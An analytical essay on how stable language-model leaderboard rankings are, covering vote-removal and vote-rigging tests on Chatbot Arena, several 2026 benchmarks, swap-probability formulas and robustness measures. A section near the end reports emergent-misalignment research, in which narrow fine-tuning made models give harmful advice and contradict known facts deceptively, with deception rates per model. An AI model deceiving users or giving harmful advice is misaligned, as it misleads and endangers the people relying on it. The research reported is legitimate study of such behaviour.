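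MT-Bench compares six models on 80 prepared questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that changing its leader requires removing a larger share of votes because experts chose the winners and the questions were designed to separate models. The experts can't be the whole reason, since in the same study, changing the leader in the version judged by a language model required removing 1.67% of comparisons, compared with at most 0.25% for the arenas. The number of models also matters, because each of MT-Bench's six models takes part in about a third of its comparisons, compared with an average of about 3% for the 64 models in the Chatbot Arena data. Removing the same share of one model's votes therefore removes about ten times as large a share of all votes on MT-Bench.

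The rest of the Chatbot Arena order hardly changed. Oyarhoseini and colleagues chose 30 votes to disrupt the whole ranking as much as possible. Removing them left τ at about 0.994, which means that about six of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Reversing 30 instead left τ at about 0.985, or about 15 pairs. Changing randomly chosen votes had almost no effect.

τ can be high even when the leader is fragile, because a swap between first and second place lowers it by only 0.001. Most of the other pairs are far apart, since the list runs from GPT-4 down to small open models, and no 30 votes could close those gaps. Models with close scores can easily swap places anywhere in the list. Huang and colleagues needed to remove only one vote to change which models were in the top ten, and one to change the top 20. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed 13 times as many changes on average to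 make a swap look statistically secure, with no overlap between the two models' margins, as to produce the swap alone.

### Choosing votes by effect or by prompt

A split by prompt type groups votes by a trait that can be named in advance, such as whether the prompt asks for a story, while a worst-case search chooses which votes to remove by their effect on the ranking. The same lead can look very different under the two methods.

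In November 2026, Carbon led Argon by 7 points overall but trailed by 3 points in creative writing, which supplied 16% of the votes. If the overall gap is roughly the vote-weighted average of the category gaps, Carbon must have led by about 9 points on everything else. Argon would go ahead only if creative writing made up about 75% of the votes, and reaching that share by removing other votes would mean deleting 78% of the data. A worst-case search could close the same gap by deleting about 1% of one model's votes, if the votes resemble those in the invented example.

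The 75% figure can help people choose a model. Someone whose work is nearly all fiction has a reason to ignore the overall leader, but someone who occasionally asks for a story does not. The top four models for creative writing are within 7 points of one another, so even a novelist has little reason to rely on their exact order. The 1% figure doesn't help with this choice, because no group of users corresponds to all voters except those whose votes happened to hurt one model.

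A worst-case search is useful for judging a claim about first place. If removing two votes can change the leader, the evidence is too weak to call that leader the best model. If it takes thousands, the lead doesn't depend on a few odd votes, but it could still disappear on another type of prompt. On MT-Bench, changing the leader took 92 removals, which supports GPT-4's lead on those 80 questions but provides no direct evidence about SQL or French.

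The search is relevant to vote-rigging because an attacker would also choose votes by their effect. An outsider can only add votes, not delete them. On the Chatbot Arena data, nine well-chosen additions changed the leader, even when each new vote went to the higher-rated of the two models. Arena chooses which two models a voter compares, so an attacker could vote only on the pairs it offered. Under that restriction, Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed an average of about 74 actions across their datasets to move a chosen model into or out of a top group.

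## Small benchmarks where the leader stays first and the middle moves

On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes changed the leader but left most of the order below first place intact. On several smaller benchmarks from 2026, by contrast, the leader usually stays first when researchers change the mix of subjects or tasks, while other models trade places. A wide lead is a likely explanation, but a leader can also stay first because the rankings before and after the change share most of their data.

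### Results from five benchmarks

In *CAUSALVERIFY*, Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 100 artificial datasets and asked for code that estimates the effect of one thing on another, such as a policy on wages. The datasets belong to four families, each needing a different statistical method. A model passes if its estimate is within 50% of the reference estimate. Pass rates ran from 10% to 88%, and the models ranked in the same order at every tolerance the researchers tried between 10% and 100%.

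In *LivingArena* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2026), ten models wrote questions for one another. A model gains points by answering correctly or by stumping its opponent, and loses a point if any of three judge models rejects its question as faulty. Questioners normally choose among six domains, which might let them favour their best subjects. To check for this, the researchers ran a separate tournament in each domain and combined the six results with equal weight.

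*DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026) tested seven models on building dashboards (web pages of linked charts) for 120 tasks. The human-made dashboard behind each task was the eighth competitor. A judge model compared the dashboards in pairs, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned its choices into a ranking.

*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 42 models on 899 multiple-choice questions from 261 fields of study, then ranked the models again on random subsets of the questions.

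*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ranked 21 models on how well they judge other models' conversations. Each item pairs two conversations about the same document, one with a planted flaw. The judge must identify the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw. GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, and the researchers later repeated the test with conversations written by Claude Opus 4.7.

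The last row of the table adds *CoEval*, which compared domains with one another.

| Benchmark | Systems | Change | τ | What moved | What held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalVerify | 7 | One of four method families removed | 0.81 to 1.00 | Places 3 to 5 | The top two and the bottom two, as groups |
| LivingArena | 10 | Six domains weighted equally | 0.91 | 3rd swapped with 4th, and 9th with 10th | First and second |
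| DashArena | 8 | One of 14 topics removed | At least 0.857 | No system by more than two places | The main tiers |
| Noah's Ark | 42 | Random half of the questions | 0.89 on average (top ten) | About 2.5 of the 45 pairs in the top ten | First place in 94% of draws |
| RankJudge | 21 | New author for the conversations | 0.91 (19 of the 21) | GPT-5.5 from 2nd to 7th, Claude Opus 4.7 from 11th to 3rd | First place |
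| CoEval | 6 | Four domains compared with one another | 0.19 on average | First place and most others | Nothing |

For CausalVerify, a τ of 0.81 means that two of the 21 model pairs changed order. CausalVerify reports that the same two models stayed on top, but those two may have swapped with each other. On DashArena, giving every topic equal weight swapped only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, two models in the middle of the ranking.

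One of the two swaps on LivingArena was at the bottom of the ranking, between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These models were only 2 Elo points apart in the main tournament, and they also traded places in another tournament with a free choice of domain, so their swap isn't evidence of a domain effect.

### Three leaders in four domains

Three different models led the four domains in *CoEval*. GPT-4o mini ranked first in clinical reasoning but fifth of six in mathematics, while Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked fifth in code explanation and first in mathematics. The rankings for code explanation and mathematics were closer to opposite than to identical (τ = −0.41).

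Each domain has only 25 questions, so the rankings are noisy, but it is still unlikely that one model is best in all four. Gemini Flash led legal analysis in nearly all of the 2,000 bootstrap redraws, so it is the only model that could plausibly lead every domain. Other models led most redraws in the remaining three domains, so Gemini Flash led at most 12% in clinical reasoning, 40% in code explanation and 15% in mathematics. If the domains are independent, it would lead all three less than 1% of the time.

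CoEval and LivingArena differ less than they appear to in the table. CoEval's figure compares single domains, while LivingArena's compares two rankings that each combine several domains. LivingArena's six single-domain rankings have an average pairwise τ of only 0.49, and four models came first in at least one. GPT-5.5 came first in three domains and second in the other three, which kept it first in the combined ranking.

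GPT-5.2's first place in humanities and social science means little. It came ninth or tenth in every other domain. Questions in humanities and social science stumped the answering model only 1.4% of the time, about 13 times in 900 rounds, so the scores depended mostly on which models' questions the judges rejected. The average τ among the other five domains is 0.65.

### How likely two models are to swap

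*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) gives figures for calculating how often models should trade places. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, so Jha could rank the models separately by each group's choices. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time, yet they ranked the six models identically.

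Suppose model A leads model B by g points according to one group. Under the other group's choices, A's score shifts by a and B's by b, so the lead becomes g + a − b. If a − b follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the two models swap when a − b is below −g. The probability of that is

P(swap) = Φ(−g ÷ s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Only the ratio of the gap to the spread matters, so doubling both leaves the probability unchanged.

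In Jha's data, changing the group shifted a model's win rate with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The difference between two models' shifts had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, close to the √2 × 1.9, or 2.7, that one would expect if models shifted independently. With s = 2.6, the gaps between neighbours on the six-model leaderboard give these probabilities:

| Gap between neighbours | Chance of a swap |
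|---|---|
| 11.1 points | about 0.001% |
| 2.9 points | 13% |
| 2.8 points | 14% |
| 2.5 points | 17% |
| 0.8 points | 38% |

A gap of 4.3 points would bring the chance down to 5%.

The same formula shows why longer leaderboards rarely keep their exact order. If K models are evenly spaced, there are K − 1 gaps between neighbours, and the chance of at least one swap is

1 − (1 − Φ(−g ÷ s))^(K − 1).

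Adding models within the same range of scores narrows the gaps between them and adds pairs that could swap. Jha's six models span about 20 points. If they were evenly spaced, they would be 4 points apart, and the chance of at least one swap would be 0.28. With ten models over the same range, the gaps would be 2.2 points and the chance would be 0.86. With 20 models, the chance would be 0.9997.

These figures assume that each model's score shifts independently of the others. That is doubtful for two models from the same developer, whose scores may rise and fall together, making them less likely to swap. The formula also treats the gaps between neighboring models as independent, although every model except the first and last borders two gaps. When a model's score falls, it moves closer to the model below and further from the one above, so the true chance of at least one swap is slightly higher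 than the formula gives.

Jha checked the 0.28 by redrawing the comparisons, and at least one model changed place in 28% of redraws. The match is probably a coincidence, because the 0.28 assumes evenly spaced models and the real leaderboard isn't evenly spaced. Its closest pair has a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance that at least one pair swaps can't be lower than that. With the real gaps, the formula gives 0.61. The redraws give a lower figure because they keep the same two groups of people, whose disagreements happened to leave the order intact. The 0.86 for ten models is therefore an untested prediction, and it would be higher for models that cluster together.

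### Wide gaps at the top

Under the formula, the simplest explanation for a steady leader is a wide gap below first place and a crowded middle. LivingArena's equal-weight ranking fits this explanation well. GPT-5.5 led by 58 Elo points, while third, fourth and fifth place were within 23 points of one another. Both swaps were between models less than 20 points apart, and no model crossed the gaps of more than 80 points below fifth and eighth place.

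A wide gap can also keep a group of models in the lead without settling which of them is best. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) asked 47 people to rate how closely ten chatbots' answers to 62 questions matched reference answers. On a scale where 0% is a perfect match, Claude scored 47.0% and Gemini 49.4%, while the other eight scored between 77.6% and 80.5%. Claude and Gemini took the top two places in all 10,000 bootstrap redraws, while the ranks of the other eight were unstable. But Claude and Gemini each led in three of the six domains, so it is unclear which should rank first.

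The leader can stay first while the middle moves even if no model has a speciality. If the abilities of ten models were random draws from a normal distribution, the average gap between first and second would be about 2.2 times the average gap between fifth and sixth. If the scores spanned 20 points, those gaps would be about 3.5 and 1.6 points. With Jha's spread of 2.6 points, first and second would then swap 9% of the time, and fifth and sixth 27% of the time.

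### First place can only fall

A model in the middle of a ranking can move up or down, but the leader can only move down. The leader's rank would therefore be steadier even if the score gaps between neighboring models were all equal.

In the earlier example of ten evenly spaced models, any two neighbours have a 20% chance of swapping places. Counting only swaps between neighbours, the leader keeps its place 80% of the time. A middle model has to avoid swaps with both neighbours, which happens about 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). If the gaps follow the normal pattern above, the leader keeps its place 91% of the time and a middle model 54%.

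Last place has the same advantage because it can only rise, so an evaluator can compare the two. If first place is much steadier than last, as it was on LivingArena, the leader must have some other advantage, such as a wider gap to the next model.

### Real specialities

Models in the middle may also move because each is good at different things. In RankJudge, the clearest example, GPT-5.5 ranked second when it had written the conversations and seventh when Claude Opus 4.7 had written them, while Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to third. Among the other 19 models, only about eight of the 171 pairs changed order. Chance is unlikely to explain why the two models that changed roles moved so much more than the rest. Tang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's drop to a bias in favour of its own writing.

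Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first both times and had not generated either set of items. It led the original ranking by 92 Elo points, so its odds of judging a given item correctly were about 1.7 times those of the runner-up. But it may have had a small advantage in both tests, because the researchers had used it to help list the types of flaws that judges have to recognize.

A high rank in one subject isn't enough to show that a model specialises in it. On Noah's Ark, Qwen2-72B-Instruct ranked 32nd of 42 overall but tied for first in philosophy, which had only 13 questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the overall leader, ranked first in eight of the 12 broad disciplines. The four it didn't lead include philosophy, agronomy and history. Jin and colleagues caution against drawing firm conclusions from disciplines with fewer than 30 questions.

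A model showing the same weakness on new questions would be better evidence. Chen and colleagues tested for this by splitting LivingArena's games into two halves. In domains where a model had failed a question in the first half, it failed 18.3% of later questions written by other people, compared with 3.6% in domains where it had no earlier failure. But a model that is weak at everything would produce the same result, and two of the ten models answered only about two-thirds of all questions correctly. Isolating specialities would require first subtracting each model's overall failure rate.

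### Rankings that share data

In the CausalVerify and DashArena checks, each new ranking uses most of the data behind the original. This overlap alone produces high agreement, as with the leave-one-out rankings of imaginary creatures. If CausalVerify's four families were equal in size and had nothing in common, removing one would still give an average τ of about 0.67, or about 0.83 for DashArena's 14 topics under the same assumptions. The lowest reported values were 0.81 for CausalVerify and 0.857 for DashArena. CausalVerify's result is therefore modest evidence that the same models do well across its families, and DashArena's is weaker evidence that the same holds across its topics.

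CoEval shows that a stable overall ranking can hide disagreement between domains. Its single-domain rankings agree at a τ of only 0.19, yet ranking the models by average place gives the same order as pooled scores, apart from a tie for last. Leaving out one domain changes the order of at most two of the 15 pairs. Top-1 retention is a better indicator of the instability here, because GPT-4o mini overtakes Gemini Flash for first place when mathematics is left out.

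Random subsets have the same problem. If a subset contains a fraction f of the items, drawn without replacement, the gap between two models varies between subsets by

√((1 − f) ÷ f)

times its ordinary standard error. For half the items this factor is 1, so the results can be read like those of an ordinary bootstrap. For 90% of the items it is only 0.33, and even a doubtful lead will nearly always survive.

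On Noah's Ark, the leader stayed first in 94% of draws that used half the questions, 98% of those that used 70%, and 100% of those that used 90%. The 94% figure implies that the leader's margin over the runner-up, 53.17% to 49.92%, is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of two. Jin and colleagues say that gaps below about 2 points can't be resolved, but for these two models the limit seems to be closer to 4 points.

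DashArena's leader, GPT-5.5, stayed first in all 300 samples of 100 tasks. Each sample contains five-sixths of the tasks, so the standard deviation of the lead across samples is only 0.45 times its standard error on the full test. A lead of only 1.3 standard errors would therefore have a better than even chance of holding in all 300 samples, which is how GPT-5.5 could stay first every time even though its confidence interval overlapped that of the human-made dashboards. The average τ across all eight systems rose with sample size, from 0.81 for 25 tasks to 0.945 for 100, partly because larger samples contain more of the full test.

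LivingArena and RankJudge don't have this problem, because they tested the models on new questions or conversations the second time. A leader staying first is therefore stronger evidence in these two benchmarks than in the other three, even though each of the two made only one such comparison.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations can be true of the same leaderboard. Each predicts something that an evaluator can check:

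| Explanation | Check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap at the top, crowded middle | Divide each gap by its standard error | Large for the leader, below two for most middle pairs |
| First place can only fall | Compare first place with last | Both are about equally steady |
| Middle models have specialities | Repeat the test with new items from the same domains | The same models rise and fall in the same domains |
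| The rankings share data | Compare parts with no items in common | Agreement drops sharply |

Close scores are enough to explain the changes in rank between the random halves of Noah's Ark. The models from fourth to tenth place are separated by 0.2 to 1.5 points. If the gap between any two models varies by about 2 points between draws, as it seems to for the top two, the swap formula predicts that about 3.5 of the 45 pairs in the top ten will change order. The reported τ of 0.89 implies that about 2.5 did, which suggests that most gaps vary by a little less than 2 points. There is no sign of another cause. The halves were stratified to have the same mix of disciplines, so models' strengths in particular disciplines had little chance to affect the ranking.

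RankJudge needs a different explanation because its two largest moves coincide with the change of author. The published summaries for DashArena and CausalVerify don't show whether models in the middle move because their scores are close together or because they are better at different kinds of task. A baseline that removes random groups of tasks, instead of topics or families, would separate the two explanations.

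CoEval's largest rank changes across domains are probably real, since GPT-4o mini ranked first in mathematics in only 0.1% of redraws but first in clinical reasoning in 88%. The smaller changes are harder to interpret because each domain has only 25 questions.

### A crowded top above a stable order

The opposite pattern appears on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the leaderboard's six benchmarks. Its statistical method estimates a single general ability for each model, separately from skills that help on only one benchmark, and adjusts for the model's size, type of tuning and submitter.

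Ranking the models by this general ability gave an order similar to the original, with a ρ of 0.86 and a τ of 0.66. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did.

That is far more movement than the overall agreement would suggest. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with a ρ of 0.86, about half of the top 1% would have stayed there. The bottom of the list was closer to that expectation, with 64% of the lowest 1% staying in place.

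There are two likely reasons. First, many entries are modified versions of the same few base models, so the best of them may have nearly equal general ability. That would put g close to zero in the swap formula, giving each pair about a 50% chance of swapping. Second, the winner's curse is strong when only 40 of 4,000 models are selected.

Some of what Hardy and colleagues call noise and remove is useful skill. For instance, models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the leaderboard's instruction-following test than their general ability would predict. The adjustment doesn't count this skill, so a model might lose its place in the top 1%, but someone who needs a model to follow instructions would still want to count it.

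As on Chatbot Arena, changes at the top barely affect τ. Moving all of the top 40 to the bottom of the top tenth would lower τ by less than 0.004, so nearly all the swaps that lowered it to 0.66 must have been further down the list.

### Wording for each result

A claim such as "the ranking is robust" could describe almost any of these results, including a leader that changed in one domain out of four. The following wordings are narrower, with X and Y standing for models:

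| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| X has a clear lead in every separate domain | "X is the best of these models in all six domains." |
| X stays first when each domain is left out | "X's first place does not depend on any single domain." |
| X stays first under equal and unequal weights | "X ranks first under both weightings, though not in every domain." |
| X stays first in 94% of random halves | "X probably leads on questions like these, but its lead is not conclusive." |
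| Middle models swap by no more than chance predicts | "Third to seventh place form a tier." |
| Middle models move the same way on new items | "Y is stronger in law than its overall rank suggests." |
| Different models have clear leads in different domains | "No model is best throughout. X leads in law and Y in mathematics." |
| The top is crowded but the wider order holds | "These 40 models are among the best, in no reliable order." |

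For LivingArena, the wording about weights fits GPT-5.5, which won three of the six domains. For DashArena, GPT-5.5 had the highest score and no single topic accounts for the main tiers, but its dashboards may be no better than the human-made ones.

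## What a stable ranking says about robustness

A system's rank depends on which other systems are on the leaderboard, but robustness is a property of one system. The international standard ISO 24029, quoted in *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026), defines robustness as "the ability of the system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". On the rebuilt ImageNet test, models kept nearly the same order while their accuracy fell by more than ten points, so the ranking was stable even though the models weren't robust.

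Paul and colleagues describe two ways to test robustness. One measures how far an input can change before the output goes wrong, such as how many pixels of a street scene someone must alter before a self-driving car misses an object. The other checks that performance stays above a set level, say 90%, in every kind of weather, because a test of consistency alone would also pass a system that always fails.

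### Resistance to emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it misbehave on unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In the original experiment, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful advice on other topics.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ranked eight open-weight models by how susceptible they are. They fine-tuned each model separately on 13 datasets, such as incorrect legal advice, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after. The score for each kind is

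(rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before),

so a model that goes from misbehaving 20% of the time to 60% scores 0.5. The researchers left out test questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, because bad legal advice from a model trained on bad legal advice isn't emergent.

Averaged over everything, Qwen3.8-27B was the least susceptible at 0.001, followed by Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Four models scored between 0.197 and 0.236. Llama-3.3-70B (0.306) and Ministral-3-14B (0.565) were the most susceptible. The researchers checked this order in several ways:

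| Rankings compared | ρ |
|---|---|
| Any two fine-tuning datasets, on average | 0.80 |
| The maths and medical datasets (lowest pair) | 0.33 |
| All 13 datasets and any 12 of them (lowest) | 0.905 |
| Default scoring thresholds and 14 alternatives (lowest) | 0.976 |

The leave-one-out figure is the least informative because the scores it compares share most of their datasets. Even if the 13 datasets were unrelated, the correlation between the scores would be about 0.96.

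The average ρ of 0.80 is better evidence because it comes from comparing separate datasets, but we can infer little from it about the middle of the ranking. If the top two and bottom two models kept their places on every dataset while the other four finished in random order, the average ρ would still be 0.88. The real figure is lower, so models near the ends must sometimes move too. They must have moved between the maths and medical datasets, where ρ is below 0.76, the value it would have if only the middle four models reversed their order.

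Domingues and colleagues count only one pair of neighbouring models as tied, the two Gemma 3 models, because the bootstrap intervals of all other neighbours don't overlap. But the bootstrap redraws only test questions, so the intervals don't account for the choice of fine-tuning datasets. They also don't capture variation between training runs, because each model was trained only once per dataset, so the middle four models are better treated as a single tier.

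Qwen3.8-27B's first place is uncertain for a different reason. The researchers used a low-compute fine-tuning method that adjusts small parts added to a model, and in this model it reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers. They suggest that this may explain why the model barely changed. If so, the model might be far more susceptible to another fine-tuning method. Splitting the results by dataset can't test this, because the researchers used the same method on all 13 datasets.

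### An unstable order near the ceiling

A ranking can also be unstable because every system does well. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) tested whether language models apply honesty, autonomy and confidentiality as different professions require. A doctor, for example, may withhold information that would seriously harm the patient, whereas a lawyer owes honesty first to the court. The researchers wrote 107 scenarios in medicine, law, finance and national security, and collected ten responses to each from 12 models. Three judge models marked both the recommended action and the reason given for it.

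The recommended actions scored 95.9% on average. The share of responses that gave the correct professional reason ranged from 25.6% to 76.9% across models. When the researchers removed one domain at a time, the ranking by reasons still correlated with the original at ρ = 0.95 or higher, while the correlation for the ranking by actions fell as low as 0.78.

If the four domains were unrelated and equal in size, overlap alone would produce a leave-one-out correlation of about 0.87. The ranking by reasons is more stable than that, but the ranking by actions is not. It would be a mistake to choose a model by the action ranking, because the scores are high, a single scenario changes a score by almost a point, and a score of 96% on 107 scenarios has a standard error of up to 1.9 points.

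The instability means that the test is too easy to separate the models, not that they act badly in some professions. A buyer who needs acceptable actions could choose on price, while one who needs answers that cite the right professional rule should look at the other ranking. All three judges were also among the 12 models tested, which is a concern for both rankings, although they weren't shown which model had written each response.

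High average scores can hide failures. In a separate experiment, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi raised the stakes of a scenario without changing what the professional rules required. Scores in the low-stakes and high-stakes versions differed by 10.3 points on average, with severe failures in a few places.

### Rewriting the input

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) separates two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is how little a model's choices vary when it gets the same prompt again. Perturbation stability is how little they vary when someone changes details of the prompt that shouldn't matter. A model can have the first without the second, for instance if it always gives one answer to one wording and a different answer to a paraphrase.

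Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, measured how such changes affect a whole leaderboard of embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can find texts with similar meanings. Frank and Afli had a language model rewrite the test texts in eight ways, including paraphrasing, summarizing, expanding and translating, then scored the embedding models again.

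| | English data | Multilingual data |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 11 | 9 |
| Datasets | 19 | 13 |
| Average drop in score | 8.4 points | 2.0 points |
| Average drop without translation | 4.6 points | 2.7 points |
| Mean τ | 0.555 | 0.761 |
| Pairs in opposite order (from τ) | 12 of 55 | 4 of 36 |

On the English data, NV-Embed-v2 fell from first place to fourth, and F2LLM-v2-4B rose from second to first. The four models tested on both datasets also lost more on English (5.0 points) than on multilingual data (1.5 points), so the choice of models doesn't explain the difference.

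Whether the change of leader matters depends on how the model will be used. Translation caused the largest drops on English data, particularly for models trained only on English. As Frank and Afli point out, a firm whose documents and searches are all in English can ignore those drops. It should rank the models on paraphrased and shortened texts alone, which may change the order again.

Some rewrites may also have changed the right answer. Human raters gave the rewrites an average of 4.1 out of 5 for quality. In a smaller check, people rated how similar two sentences were before and after paraphrasing, and 12% of the ratings moved by more than one point on a 0-to-5 scale. Part of the drop may come from faulty test items, though that wouldn't easily explain why some models lost much more than others.

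### Does consistency follow from competence?

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue roughly that models become consistent simply by getting better at a task. If so, an ordinary score would be enough to judge both performance and consistency. They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets, ranging from judging whether a film review is positive (IMDB) to graduate-level science (GPQA). Each question came in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases, different examples or random extra characters. A model counted as consistent on a question only if its answer was the same in all 24.

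Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency, and each extra point of accuracy was associated with about 1.05 more points of consistency. The researchers conclude that models are already reliable on older, easier tasks, and that measuring robustness separately may deserve less attention.

Accuracy and consistency are related, but the relationship is probably strong because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. It is much weaker between two models on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in accuracy, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy went with a 40-point gap in consistency. Someone choosing between those two models would learn little about their consistency from their accuracy.

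Two other studies also found that higher-scoring models are not always more robust. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test, with 32 combinations of wording, option order and number of examples. Some accurate models were still unstable across prompts. Frank and Afli compared small and large embedding models from three families. The larger ones scored higher, but the gap between scores on original and rewritten texts stayed at around five points in most cases.

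*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the argument. It contains 544 prompts that almost anyone can answer, in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

Their results use two measures that *Don't Pass@k* (2025) also describes. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If a model has a 97% chance of being right on each attempt and its errors are independent, its pass@4 is above 99.99% and its pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. The exam also has a stricter version that requires consistency across the whole family of variants as well as across repeated attempts.

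The top five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try. Given several attempts, each solved every family at least once. On the strict version they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) lists the top three as GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon.

These figures are close to those Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report for film reviews, where accuracy was 95% to 97% and consistency 81% to 94%. The measures differ, since one requires identical answers and the other correct ones. But the studies disagree more about whether such figures are good enough than about the facts. The figures are probably good enough for sorting film reviews, but one failure in every seven easy tasks may be too many for an unattended automated process.

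Both studies also support part of the argument about competence. On the exam, the gap between the share of families a model solved at least once and the share it solved every time ranged from 7.6 points for the most reliable model to 80.1 for the least. If the strict version takes four attempts at each of four variants, a model with 97% accuracy and independent errors would finish 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of families without a mistake. The leading models did much better because their mistakes fell repeatedly on the same families.

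The exam overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the selection may slightly favour OpenAI's models. The selection can't explain why a model that answers a set of questions correctly 97% of the time doesn't answer them correctly every time.

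A one-try leaderboard would hide most of the differences among the top five models, which are at most 2 points apart on one try but up to 12 points apart on the strict score, which requires consistency. With 136 families, a strict score of 86% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the test can distinguish the best of the five from the worst, but not most models ranked next to each other.

### Five claims about a leading system

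The word "robust" can stand for several claims about a system at the top of a leaderboard, and each needs its own evidence. In this invented example, three systems answer 1,000 questions in each of four domains, and the figures are percentages:

| System | History | Law | Biology | Map reading | Mean | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 92 | 88 | 84 | 38 | 75.5 | 38 |
| Y | 85 | 82 | 80 | 30 | 69.3 | 30 |
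| Z | 80 | 84 | 70 | 33 | 66.8 | 33 |

X leads in every domain and still gets 62% of the map-reading questions wrong. Whether it deserves to be called robust depends on the claim:

| Claim | Evidence needed | Does X qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| First on this test | A lead in the aggregate score that is large compared with its standard error over items | Yes |
| First in every subset | A clear lead over every rival in each subset separately | Yes |
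| Ahead by more than domains vary | An average lead that is large compared with its standard error over domains | Yes |
| Adequate in the worst subset | A lowest subset score above a level set in advance | No, unless 38% is enough |
| Likely to stay first in untested domains | Results from new domains, or from many domains sampled at random | Not shown |

To check the first two claims, we assume that any two systems disagree on 20% of questions. X leads Y by 6.3 points overall, with a standard error of 0.7 under this assumption. X's smallest lead in any domain is 4 points, or 2.8 standard errors, which narrowly remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons (two rivals in four domains).

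To test whether X's lead is large relative to its variation across domains, the evaluator treats each domain as one observation. X leads Y by 7, 6, 4 and 8 points, an average of 6.25. The standard deviation of these leads is 1.7, so the standard error of the average is 1.7 ÷ √4, or 0.85, and the average lead is 7.3 standard errors. X leads Z by 12, 4, 14 and 5 points, and that average lead is 3.5 standard errors. With only four domains the threshold is 3.2 standard errors instead of the usual two, so X passes against both. Oh's three checks describe the same spread of leads but can't replace this test.

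X's lead in a new domain is harder to predict than its average lead. If the four domains were a random sample and the leads followed a normal distribution, the 95% range for X's lead in a fifth domain would be about 0 to 12 points over Y and −9 to 26 points over Z. Z is therefore more likely than Y to beat X in a new domain, even though Z is further behind on average.

Leading in every tested domain is also weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds. If a system leads in all k domains of a random sample, the 95% lower confidence limit on the share of similar domains where it leads is 0.05^(1/k), which is 47% for four domains, 79% for 13 and 95% for 57. Benchmark makers rarely sample domains at random, so these limits may be too high.

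The order of these systems in a new domain can be fairly predictable even when their scores are not. X's scores run from 38 to 92, and the same calculation gives a range for its score in a fifth domain that covers the whole scale from 0 to 100.

### The worst-subset score

The worst-subset score is a system's lowest score on any subset of the test. It comes closest to what Paul and colleagues describe, since a system whose worst-subset score is above the required level is above that level on every subset. It can also be calculated without comparing the system to others.

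A system that leads in every subset has the best worst-subset score on the leaderboard. So in the example, a buyer who needs map reading can't solve the problem by switching to Y or Z. The buyer can either avoid using X on maps or find a system that isn't on the leaderboard.

The emergent-misalignment results include a real example of a model ranking well but performing poorly. The deception test counts a model as deceptive if it contradicts a fact it has learned or one stated in the prompt. This table compares each model's overall susceptibility with the share of its answers that the judge models marked as deceptive. The last column adds the average change to the starting rate.

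| Model | Overall susceptibility | Deceptive before fine-tuning | Deceptive after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 62% | 63% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 70% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 57% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 41% | 75% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 40% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 56% | 74% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 46% | 70% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 58% | 85% |

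Qwen3.8-27B changed least during fine-tuning, but it was the second most deceptive of the eight models before it. Afterward it was the least deceptive because the others had become worse, and it still deceived in most of its answers. It ranks first because the benchmark measures change, so its rank is not a sign that it is honest.

An average can hide a bad result on one subset. Gemma-4-31B ranks second overall and scores 0.066 or less on seven kinds of misbehaviour, but it scores 0.425 on deception. The deception figures are uncertain because the two judge models agreed only moderately with a human annotator on this behaviour (0.44 and 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and that check used about 22 answers.

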